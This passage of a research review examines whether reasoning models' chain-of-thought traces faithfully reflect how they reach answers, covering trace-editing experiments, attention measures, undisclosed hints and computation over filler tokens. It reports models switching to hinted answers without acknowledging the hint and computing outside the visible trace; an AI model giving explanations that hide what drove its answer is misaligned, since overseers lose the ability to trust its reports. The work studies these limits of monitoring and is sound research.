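The text of a trace also contains clues to whether the answer is correct. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) used categories that the education researcher Alan Schoenfeld developed by watching people solve math problems. They had GPT-5 label each sentence of a response as one of eight activities, such as analysing the problem, exploring ideas, carrying out a plan or verifying a result. For 500 responses from five open reasoning models, they measured the length, the share of each activity and how often one activity followed another. They then used these measures in a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was correct.

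A large share of exploration was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer, with a coefficient of −0.54. The team standardised all measures, so an increase of one standard deviation in exploration multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.58 if everything else stays the same. Going straight from exploring to verifying (−0.45) or to giving an answer (−0.41) was also associated with lower odds of a correct answer, as was greater length (−0.36). Going from exploring to monitoring, which includes remarks about progress or confusion, was associated with higher odds (+0.41).

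These associations fit the earlier suggestion that a disorganised trace leads to both a wrong answer and an irregular attention map. But Li, Fan and colleagues report no accuracy or AUC on held-out responses, so their coefficients do not show how well text predicts correctness. With about 75 measures and 500 responses, some of the coefficients are probably unstable. Question difficulty is a possible confounder here too.

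### Whether attention adds anything

Chen and colleagues did not compare the SRQ score with probes, token confidence or features of the text, so their results do not show that attention contains any information about certainty or correctness that those measures lack. It might still do so, for example by showing that the model is drawing on an abandoned approach even when the trace is tidy and every token has a high probability. Errors like the one in the problem about Grady's cubes may be a good place to look for such information, because there the answer went wrong after the trace had reached the intended result. A probe or text reader that stopped at the closing think tag would probably have predicted 35 and missed the error.

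A fair comparison would involve sampling many responses to each question and predicting which are correct from trace length, token confidence and the text. The geometric SRQ scores would then be added to see whether predictions improve on new questions, calculating AUC separately for each question. An increase from 0.70 to 0.80 would show that attention adds information, whereas an increase to only 0.71 would mean that it mostly duplicates the measures that need less compute.

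A test for certainty should check whether orderly attention predicts how often the model gives the same answer when it writes the response again, and it should include wrong answers as well as right ones. Orderly attention could be a sign of certainty if attention is just as orderly when the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, but not if it is orderly only when the answer is right.

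## Experiments that edit the text of the trace

Another way to test whether an answer depends on a trace is to rewrite part of the trace and see whether the answer changes. This requires no access to activations or attention weights, and researchers were doing it before thinking models existed.

### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler

Lanham, Chen and colleagues proposed four edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They asked an ordinary chat model with 175 billion parameters to reason step by step on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning averaged four sentences, compared with 144 in the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied. The table applies each edit to the triangle problem.

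| Edit | Reasoning after the edit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | I need the third side. | The model answers at once |
| Added mistake | I need the third side. 25 + 144 = 196, so the hypotenuse is 14. | The model continues reasoning, then answers |
| Paraphrase | First find the hypotenuse: 25 plus 144 is 169, which makes it 13. | The model continues reasoning, then answers |
| Filler | ... ... ... ... | The model answers at once |

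Truncating the trace changed more than 60 percent of answers on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but fewer than 10 percent on three sets of school science questions. Adding mistakes produced almost the same ranking of tasks. Filler did not raise accuracy on any task, so the benefit of reasoning does not come just from having more tokens to compute with. Paraphrasing left accuracy about the same, so the exact wording probably did not encode useful information beyond its meaning.

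Answers can depend on reasoning even when it barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point, yet truncating the reasoning or adding mistakes to it affected the answers more than on any other task except AQuA. Dependence on reasoning also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without reasoning.

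### What a changed answer proves

If editing the trace changes the answer, the model is "not ignoring the reasoning", as *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) puts it. But the disruption, rather than the missing content, may have caused the change. Long strings of filler slightly lowered accuracy on some of Lanham and colleagues' tasks, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

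The specific new answer therefore matters. If the trace gives the hypotenuse as 14 and the model answers 31, it has almost certainly used the false number, since 5 + 12 + 14 = 31. If it answers 47, the edit may only have disrupted its reasoning.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the trace, but it may also have corrected the mistake or worked out the missing step again from the question. The trace may also contain the same information elsewhere. In the original triangle trace, deleting "25 + 144 = 169, so the hypotenuse is 13" would still leave 13 in the check and 30 in the last line.

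Multiple choice can also hide the effect of an edit. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, the correct answer is 7.2 percent, but a planted mistake leads the model to 6 percent, which is not an option, so it chooses 4.67 percent. The team says the model often picks the closest option in such cases, but 7.2 is slightly closer to 6 than 4.67 is. If the model had picked the closest option, its answer would have stayed the same even though it had followed the mistake.

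### Sound steps with a wrong last line

Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of the reasoning because the end almost always states the answer. A model given a full paraphrase could just copy the answer from it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that the same problem affects tests that corrupt individual steps.

Garcia gave models GSM8K problems with worked solutions that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". The main experiment combined either sound or corrupted steps (for example, with plus and minus swapped) with either a right or a wrong last line. The table shows the share of correct answers in each of the four conditions, with 300 problems per condition for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one.

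| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Corrupted | Right | 0.95 | 0.987 |
| Sound | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.353 |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 0.02 | 0.047 |

Both models did far better when the trace had bad steps and a correct answer line than when it had good steps and a wrong answer line. In the second case, one model gave the wrong line's answer 56 percent of the time and the other 65 percent.

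The steps still had some effect. Garcia reports 1 to 5 points of accuracy, but that range applies only when the answer line is right, which leaves little room for improvement. When the answer line is wrong, sound steps raise accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one. Averaged over right and wrong answer lines, sound steps add about 22 points in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one, while a right answer line adds about 77 and 79.

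When the solution included an answer line, corrupting its last third cut Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97 to 21 percent. After Garcia removed the line, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent, and corrupting the middle lowered it slightly more.

In another set of 60 problems, the solutions gave the important quantities at the start and never stated the answer. Corrupting the start reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80 to 3 percent, while corrupting the end reduced it only to 70 percent. On GSM8K solutions with an answer line, the model was most sensitive to corruption at the end.

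Garcia concludes that sensitivity follows the location of the answer text. This fits the GSM8K results, but the openings of the other solutions contain the quantities needed to calculate the answer, not the answer itself. The reversal is better evidence that a model can use the steps when it isn't given the result.

#### Which models Garcia tested

Three of the ten models are relevant to thinking models: R1-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Garcia mentions Qwen3's thinking mode only when describing a different test of Qwen3-8B. All three read solutions that Garcia supplied, not traces they had written between think tags. Without a supplied solution, R1-Qwen-7B solved only 1 percent of the problems, so it presumably had no room to work them out before answering.

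R1-Qwen-7B followed a wrong answer line that came after sound steps in 98 of 100 cases. Garcia compares this with 100 percent for Qwen 2.5-7B, but that test used a more forceful wrong line. On the version used for R1-Qwen-7B, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line 59 percent of the time. R1-Qwen-7B's training on reasoning traces therefore did not visibly make it less likely to follow the wrong line, although the two models also differ in other ways.

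Larger models were more resistant, with rates of 6 percent for Qwen 2.5-14B and 1 percent for Qwen 2.5-32B on that version of the test. The results for small models may therefore not carry over to large ones.

### Planted conclusions in the traces of thinking models

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on actual reasoning traces. They took finished traces for multiple-choice questions, added a different conclusion before the closing think tag and checked whether the final answer matched it. Some of the added conclusions were bare statements, and others came with a plausible argument written by GPT-4o-mini. The model either explained its answer before giving it, as usual, or had to answer immediately.

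The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the planted conclusion on GPQA-Diamond, for traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Bare statement, with explanation | Bare statement, immediate | Argued conclusion, with explanation | Argued conclusion, immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 23 | 77 | 20 | 39 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 41 | 72 | 27 | 34 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 17 | 40 | 43 | 63 |
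| QwQ-32B | 17 | 12 | 21 | 28 |

When R1-Qwen-7B had to answer immediately, it usually adopted an unsupported last line of the trace, much as it did in Garcia's experiment. When it could explain itself first, it adopted that line less than a quarter of the time. Writing the explanation often leads the model to a different answer, so the explanation is more than a summary of the trace's last line.

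In one of the team's examples, QwQ-32B's trace on a question about Tunisia ends with "The final answer should be B". The model answers B if it has to respond at once, but if it writes an explanation, it argues that option B does not fit the data and answers A.

On easier factual questions from MMLU, R1-Llama-8B matched the bare statement 75 percent of the time with an explanation and 95 percent without one. QwQ-32B matched it only 10 percent of the time with an explanation and 13 percent without one.

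A model whose final answer differs from the planted conclusion may still be relying on the rest of its trace, which supports the original conclusion and may state it several times. To tell whether the model did this or solved the problem afresh, one would need to know how often its final answer matched the original conclusion, and then repeat the test with the earlier support removed. Xiong and colleagues also point out that departing from the trace's conclusion can improve accuracy when that conclusion is wrong.

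### Attention to a stated result

These experiments suggest that some of the attention from answers to conclusions comes from copying. If the trace ends with "The perimeter is 30", the model can attend strongly to that line and copy the number, whether or not the steps before it were sound. Strong attention to a conclusion may therefore show only that the model copied it.

This affects the SRQ score, which rises when the final number attends to a correct conclusion.

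A model that copies its answer from the conclusion of its trace may still have needed the earlier steps to reach that conclusion. Garcia interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B as it wrote its own solutions and asked for the answer. The model was right 2 percent of the time after one step, 14 percent after two, 27 percent after three and 56 percent after a complete solution. An answer can thus depend on every step indirectly, through the conclusion, even if the model attends only to the last line when it answers. Weak attention to a step therefore doesn't prove that the model could have done without it.

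The position of a stated answer matters as well as its content. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the solution to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 2 percent of the time, down from 59 percent. In a related test where a neutral sentence without an answer replaced the wrong line, the model never gave the wrong line's answer. A stated result seems to influence the model most when it is near the point where the model answers, so an attention study should vary both the content and the position of the last line.

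R1-Qwen-7B would be a good model for such a study because both main attention papers include it. On competition problems whose solutions ended in a boxed answer, corrupting the last third of the solution reduced the model's accuracy from 69 to 6 percent. With the boxed answer removed, accuracy was 54 percent before any corruption, 51 percent when Garcia corrupted the end, and 39 percent when Garcia corrupted the middle. If attention reflects what the model uses, the final answer should attend more to the middle steps once the boxed answer is gone. In a long reasoning trace, an experimenter would have to remove every copy of the result.

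### Removing one step at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, the paper with the shuffled-trace control, Basu and Chakraborty also tested how 16 models' answers depend on single sentences of their reasoning. They asked each model to think step by step, deleted one sentence from its reasoning, and asked for the answer again, given the question and the remaining text. The tasks covered film-review sentiment, grade-school math, news topics, and medical, commonsense and science questions. "Necessity" is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. "Sufficiency" is the share of sentences that led to the original answer when the model saw only that sentence and the question.

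| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | Math: necessity | Math: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty then classified 22 combinations of model and task. They called the reasoning "decorative" if it raised accuracy by no more than 20 points over a direct answer and necessity was no more than 20 percent. Nine combinations (41 percent) met this definition. Six were "scaffolding", in which reasoning helped but single steps rarely mattered, and seven were "genuine", in which both figures exceeded 20. These labels describe a model's average behaviour on a task, not individual traces.

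#### Low necessity

Low necessity has harmless explanations. A model that can judge a film review without reasoning will give the same answer whichever sentence is removed, and any sentence will seem sufficient because the review is still in the prompt. In math, the model may copy the result from a remaining line. The paper does not mention removing lines that state the answer, so Garcia's objection applies.

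Kimi-K2.5 solved 96 percent of the math problems with reasoning and 2 percent without it, but removing a step changed its answer only 1.4 percent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty infer that the structure of the reasoning helps and its specific content does not. But the same figures would arise if the model needed its steps to calculate the result, wrote the result more than once, and then copied it from one of the remaining steps.

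They argue that redundancy cannot explain the lowest scores. They reason that if a model has *k* independent routes to the answer, removing a step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity should be no higher than 1/*k*. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1 percent on sentiment, they conclude that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. But the inequality implies *at most* 1,000 routes. Two complete routes would be enough to reduce necessity to zero, because removing a step from one would leave the other intact.

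#### High necessity

The highest scores are also suspect. Sentiment has only two possible answers, so random guessing would match o4-mini's original answer about half the time. But when o4-mini saw the review with a single sentence from the trace, it gave its original answer only 1.6 percent of the time, and shuffling the trace's sentences changed the answer 91 percent of the time. It is far more likely that many replies contained no answer the scoring program could read than that o4-mini reversed its judgement in nearly every case.

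Basu and Chakraborty found this kind of scoring error elsewhere. On news topics, their first program put Claude Opus's accuracy at 27 percent and its necessity at 73 percent. After they corrected the program, accuracy was 86 percent and necessity was 3.5 percent. Until someone checks o4-mini's replies in the same way, its scores are weak evidence that it uses every step.

### Planting false steps

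Xiong and colleagues also inserted false steps into traces and let the models continue reasoning. In one version, the inserted step restated the multiple-choice options with the letters shifted, so that A became B and so on. A model passed if it pointed out the mistake and kept its original conclusion, or if it accepted the new letters and changed its conclusion to match. In another, the step misquoted the option the model had chosen, and accepting the misquote should have led to a different choice.

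On GPQA-Diamond, average pass rates ranged from 46 percent for R1-Qwen-7B to 58 percent for QwQ-32B, so models often finished the trace as though the inserted step had little bearing on it. They passed more often when the step looked like backtracking. For shifted letters, QwQ-32B passed 69 percent of the time with such a step, compared with 40 percent when the step continued the previous reasoning. A step's influence can therefore depend on its wording as well as its content.

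In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted a longer piece of flawed reasoning at the start of the trace. They tested 12 open thinking models on 7,186 items, including math, code, law and reviews of scientific papers. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed reasoning and judged which conclusion the trace, the explanation and the answer each supported. To pass, a model had to keep its trace, explanation and answer consistent, or explain any change of position, both with and without the planted reasoning. The planted reasoning also had to change the conclusion of the trace or the answer.

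The models failed in 49.7 percent of cases, mainly because the parts disagreed without explanation. Failures were most common in math and code. One inconsistency in either run is enough to fail, so this figure is not the rate at which ordinary answers contradict their traces. Under Han and colleagues' definition, a model also fails if it spots the flaw within its trace, explains it and returns to its original conclusion, although Xiong and colleagues would count that as a pass.

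The studies differ on the effect of training. Basu and Chakraborty say reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the strongest predictor that a model uses its reasoning steps, but their best example is o4-mini. Han and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning after training on examples can make a model less consistent with its reasoning, even when its accuracy doesn't drop.

Xiong and colleagues made the closest comparison, testing R1-Qwen-32B and Skywork-OR1, a model made from it by further reinforcement learning. Averaged over both kinds of planted conclusion and both ways of answering, the share of answers that matched the planted conclusion fell from 41 percent for R1-Qwen-32B to 30 percent for Skywork-OR1 on GPQA-Diamond, and from 82 to 50 percent on MMLU. The planted conclusions contradicted the rest of the trace, so the extra training may have made the model rely less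 on its trace, or only made it better at rejecting a bad last line.

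## Answers that bypass the trace

If a model gives the same answer after an experimenter corrupts its trace, it may have worked from the question instead. The question can influence the answer indirectly, through the trace the model wrote in response to it. The question also stays in the context while the model writes its answer, so answer tokens can attend to it directly, for example to "5 cm" and "12 cm" in the triangle problem.

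Attention maps normalised over the trace leave out all attention from the answer to the question, so they cannot show whether the model took the answer directly from the question. The three geometric SRQ scores use the same normalised rows, so an answer could score well on all three even if the model bypassed the trace.

### Blocking attention to the question

*CASE* expresses the two routes as probabilities. If *z* is the question, *x* the trace and *y* the answer, the model produces a trace and an answer with probability

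$$p(x, y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\; p(y \mid z, x)$$

The direct route from question to answer is the *z* in the last factor. The paper counts the process as faithful if $p(y \mid z, x) = p(y \mid x)$, meaning that the question makes no further difference to the answer once the trace is fixed. This condition covers only part of faithfulness, because a process can meet it even if the trace doesn't describe the computation accurately.

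To remove the direct route, the team lets the model write its trace as usual and then masks the question, so that no answer token can attend to it in any layer or head. On multiple-choice tasks, the answer can still attend to the options. On true-or-false tasks, the mask hides only 80 percent of the question's tokens, leaving enough to identify the claim being judged. The team tested the mask both alone and as part of the full method, which also trains the model to rely on its trace.

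One of the tests keeps the trace, swaps the question for one with a different answer, and counts how often the model's answer changes. The overall faithfulness score combines this test with three others, which replace the trace with dots, cut it short, or substitute reasoning that leads to a different conclusion. These are the results for R1-Qwen-7B with the mask alone, on 500 questions per task.

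| Task | Accuracy, without and with mask | Answers changed by a new question | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 85.6% → 80.8% | 43% → 6% | 0.40 → 0.65 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 72.8% → 66.6% | 41% → 5% | 0.47 → 0.68 |
| StrategyQA (true or false) | 60.8% → 61.6% | 22% → 35% | 0.63 → 0.69 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26.0% → 26.2% | 41% → 39% | 0.69 → 0.72 |

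On the science questions, about four in ten answers changed when only the question changed. So R1-Qwen-7B used the question while answering, even though it had a finished trace. The mask nearly eliminated this effect, which suggests that most of it came through direct attention.

The mask lowered accuracy on science questions by 5 to 6 points. Some answers may have needed direct access to the question, or the model may have done worse because it had never been trained with the mask. After training to rely on its trace, the model scored 74.8 percent on ARC-Challenge both with and without the mask, so it no longer needed direct access to the question there. On ARC-Easy, the mask still lowered the trained model's accuracy by 2.4 points.

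The higher faithfulness scores are less impressive than they look. If the mask hides the question and dots replace the trace, the model has little left except the answer options. Random guessing among four options would change the answer 75 percent of the time, so the mask nearly guarantees a high score on that test. The mask also doesn't change the text of the trace, so it doesn't add any mention of a hint that the trace left out.

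Information about the question can also reach the answer through the trace without appearing in the trace's words. On StrategyQA, the team blocked a trained Llama-3.1-8B from attending to any of the question while it answered. Swapping the question still changed 65 percent of the answers, although the words of the trace stayed the same. Chance cannot easily explain this, because two independent guesses between true and false differ at most half the time. The most likely explanation is that the vectors at the trace positions carried information about the new question, because the model had computed them with that question in its context.

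This measure also has problems. When the team deleted the question before Llama-3.1-8B answered, a swap still changed 20 percent of answers on ARC-Easy, even though the model could no longer attend to the question. Differences in the answer options or random sampling may explain this. The prompts also contained worked examples with brief reasoning, so the results may not apply to long traces between think tags.

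A large raw attention weight on the question would be a reason to suspect that the answer came directly from it, but a small weight would not rule out the question's influence.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of the hint test. The experimenter picks questions that the model answers correctly, adds a hint that points to a wrong answer, and counts how often the model switches to that answer. The disclosure rate is the share of those switches in which the trace acknowledges the hint's influence. If the model switches on 60 of 200 questions and the trace acknowledges the hint's influence in 15 of those 60, the rate is 25 percent. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

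Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic examined this problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites their study for the finding that a model's reasoning can leave out important causes of its answer.

Later work shows how much disclosure varies with the hint. In *Lie to Me*, a Claude Sonnet model judged about 10,000 cases in which a text hint had influenced a reasoning model.

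| Type of hint | Cases | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The first two types apply social pressure, and the last two invite the model to break rules. The overall rate was 69.7 percent, but it depends on the mix of hints and would be 63 percent if every type counted equally. A single disclosure rate is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will treat a new kind of influence.

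Final answers mention hints much less often than traces do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for references to the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced an open reasoning model. About 88 percent of the traces referred to it, but only 33 percent of the answers did. In 11.8 percent of cases, neither did. The search relied on keywords, so these counts overstate how often the hint's influence was acknowledged. A trace that mentions a hint to dismiss it would count, even if the hint decided the answer.

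Closed models can also follow a hint without acknowledging it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on medical questions with misleading hints. The models switched to the hinted answer 72 to 82 percent of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51 percent of cases, while the other two almost never did. Companies often withhold the raw trace, so the acknowledgment rates may describe the explanation users see rather than the reasoning behind it.

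An undisclosed hint does not prove that the answer bypassed the trace, because the hint may have influenced the trace first. For example, it may have led the model to argue for the hinted option without saying why it favoured that option. The answer could then follow the argument closely. Under the definition in *CASE*, this process would be faithful because the hint worked entirely through the trace, but a reader would still not learn what caused the answer.

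One could distinguish the two cases by blocking attention from the answer to the hint after the model has finished its trace. If the model returned to its original answer, the hint had probably been affecting the answer directly. If it kept the hinted answer, the hint's influence was probably already in the trace.

When the trace mentions a hint but the answer does not, strong attention from the answer to that passage would be a reason to look more closely at the hint. If the trace also omits the hint, an attention map of the trace has no such passage to highlight. An argument written to support the hinted answer could produce the same diagonal attention pattern as an honest one.

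### Correct answers after invalid traces

Even without a hint, a correct answer does not guarantee that the steps before it are right. Errors in the steps are hard to measure in ordinary language, so Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a set of artificial word problems for which a program can determine which quantities each step should use. One problem concerns the organs of manatees in a salt marsh. The trace defines one quantity per sentence and calculates it from earlier ones. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 = 16.

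The program checks that a trace uses only quantities it has already defined, takes the right inputs at each step, calculates correctly and ends with the quantity the question asks for. The team trained small, 124-million-parameter models on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested the models on longer problems, using 4,096 problems at each length.

| Operations | Accuracy | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
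|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% (20 of 4,047) |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% (256 of 3,410) |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% (750 of 2,376) |

A valid trace was still a good sign on the hardest problems. The team's counts imply that 94 percent of valid traces there came with a correct answer, compared with 32 percent of invalid ones. (A valid trace can accompany a wrong answer because the program does not check whether a step adds or multiplies its inputs.)

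The program could not parse 352 of the 750 invalid traces, so nearly half were failures of form. Another 377 looked fine but used a wrong input somewhere. In 234 of those, the mistake happened to leave the value unchanged, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values. In ordinary arithmetic, more of these mistakes would have produced wrong answers, so 31.6 percent is not a good estimate for everyday math problems.

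Puduppully and colleagues also warn that a valid trace may not be faithful. Their program compares the trace with the problem, not with the model's internal computation, so the model could have reached its answer some other way. They add that results from small models trained on artificial problems do not transfer directly to leading systems.

Attention from the answer would not reveal most of these errors. For example, a step might use quantity A where it should use Q, when both equal 21. The last line of the trace is the same either way, so an answer that copies it should show the same attention pattern. Attention from the faulty step to earlier lines might show that the model had retrieved A, but that requires a map of attention within the trace.

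### Training on traces from other problems

In another experiment, the team trained models on traces that belonged to different problems. A model trained this way writes a well-organized solution to a different problem, then answers the question it was asked. The team also shuffled the words in the opening sentences of some training traces, and trained one model without any trace.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
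|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The 82 percent for swapped traces is easy to misread because nearly half of the problems in that column need four operations or fewer, and the model solved almost all of those. Its accuracy fell to 20 percent at 15 operations, and on longer problems it did about as well as a model that always answers zero. The model trained without traces did slightly better on familiar problems, so the swapped traces did not help. The experiment does show that a model can write a fluent trace and take its answer from elsewhere if the problem is easy enough to solve without a trace.

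With 30 percent of the trace sentences shuffled, however, the model solved 75 percent of 15-operation problems, three times the rate of the model without traces. So the model clearly benefited from writing traces, even though none of them passed the check.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm and then give a path through a maze. On the type of maze used in training, accuracy was 10.0 percent without traces and 79.9 percent with correct traces. Surprisingly, it was 83.3 percent with traces from other mazes.

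Puduppully and colleagues suggest that harder iGSM problems require more steps in sequence, while new types of maze only rearrange the same grid. This could explain why swapped traces fail on long iGSM problems. It does not explain why swapped traces work much better than no trace on familiar mazes but slightly worse on familiar iGSM problems.

Rewarding correct answers did not reliably make the traces valid. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. In one model, trained on cave-like mazes with correct traces, accuracy on that type of maze rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. In another, trained on mazes without loops, nearly all correct paths still had valid traces.

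Models trained on swapped traces would be well suited to testing whether the diagonal follows content or position. Because they have been trained to answer after a trace from another problem, the mismatch itself would not disrupt them.

### Computation over filler tokens

The maze results raise the possibility that a trace can help by giving the model more positions to compute at, regardless of its content. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit when they replaced a 2023 model's reasoning with dots. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) did find this benefit in several newer models.

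Researchers switched off written reasoning and inserted the same meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between every question and its answer. The prompt included ten solved examples in the same format. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8 to 81.8 percent on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8 to 57.0 percent on multi-step arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, and Qwen3-235B gained nothing on either task with this filler.

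The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. The team could not stop that model from reasoning in writing, so they discarded the responses in which it did, about 90 percent of the total. The remaining questions were probably easier.

The filler's position also matters. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication score by 8.9 points, but repeating it before the question raised the score by only 1.6 points. This is expected if the model used the filler positions to work on the question, because tokens placed before the question cannot attend to it.

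Experiments on Qwen3-235B complicate that explanation. On a task of counting variables in code, a filler of animal names improved accuracy. A simple classifier could predict the correct answer from the activations at the filler positions up to 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent at the same layer without filler and 20 percent by chance. But on multiplication without solved examples, a filler of counting numbers raised accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent, and accuracy was still 60.7 percent when the filler was blocked from attending to anything before it. The filler positions then held no information about the question, so the gain must have come from something else, such as a change in how the answer distributed its attention.

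Filler can also lower accuracy. With animal names as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6 percent to nearly zero because the model abandoned the short answer format. Baherwani and colleagues note that even the helpful effects of filler are small compared with those of written reasoning. They did not test filler inside a thinking model's own trace.

If the same thing happens in ordinary traces, the model could attend to a "wait" or a comma while answering and retrieve an intermediate result it never wrote down. The attention map would show the right position, but the word there would mislead a reader about what the model retrieved. Probing or patching that position could test whether the result was there.
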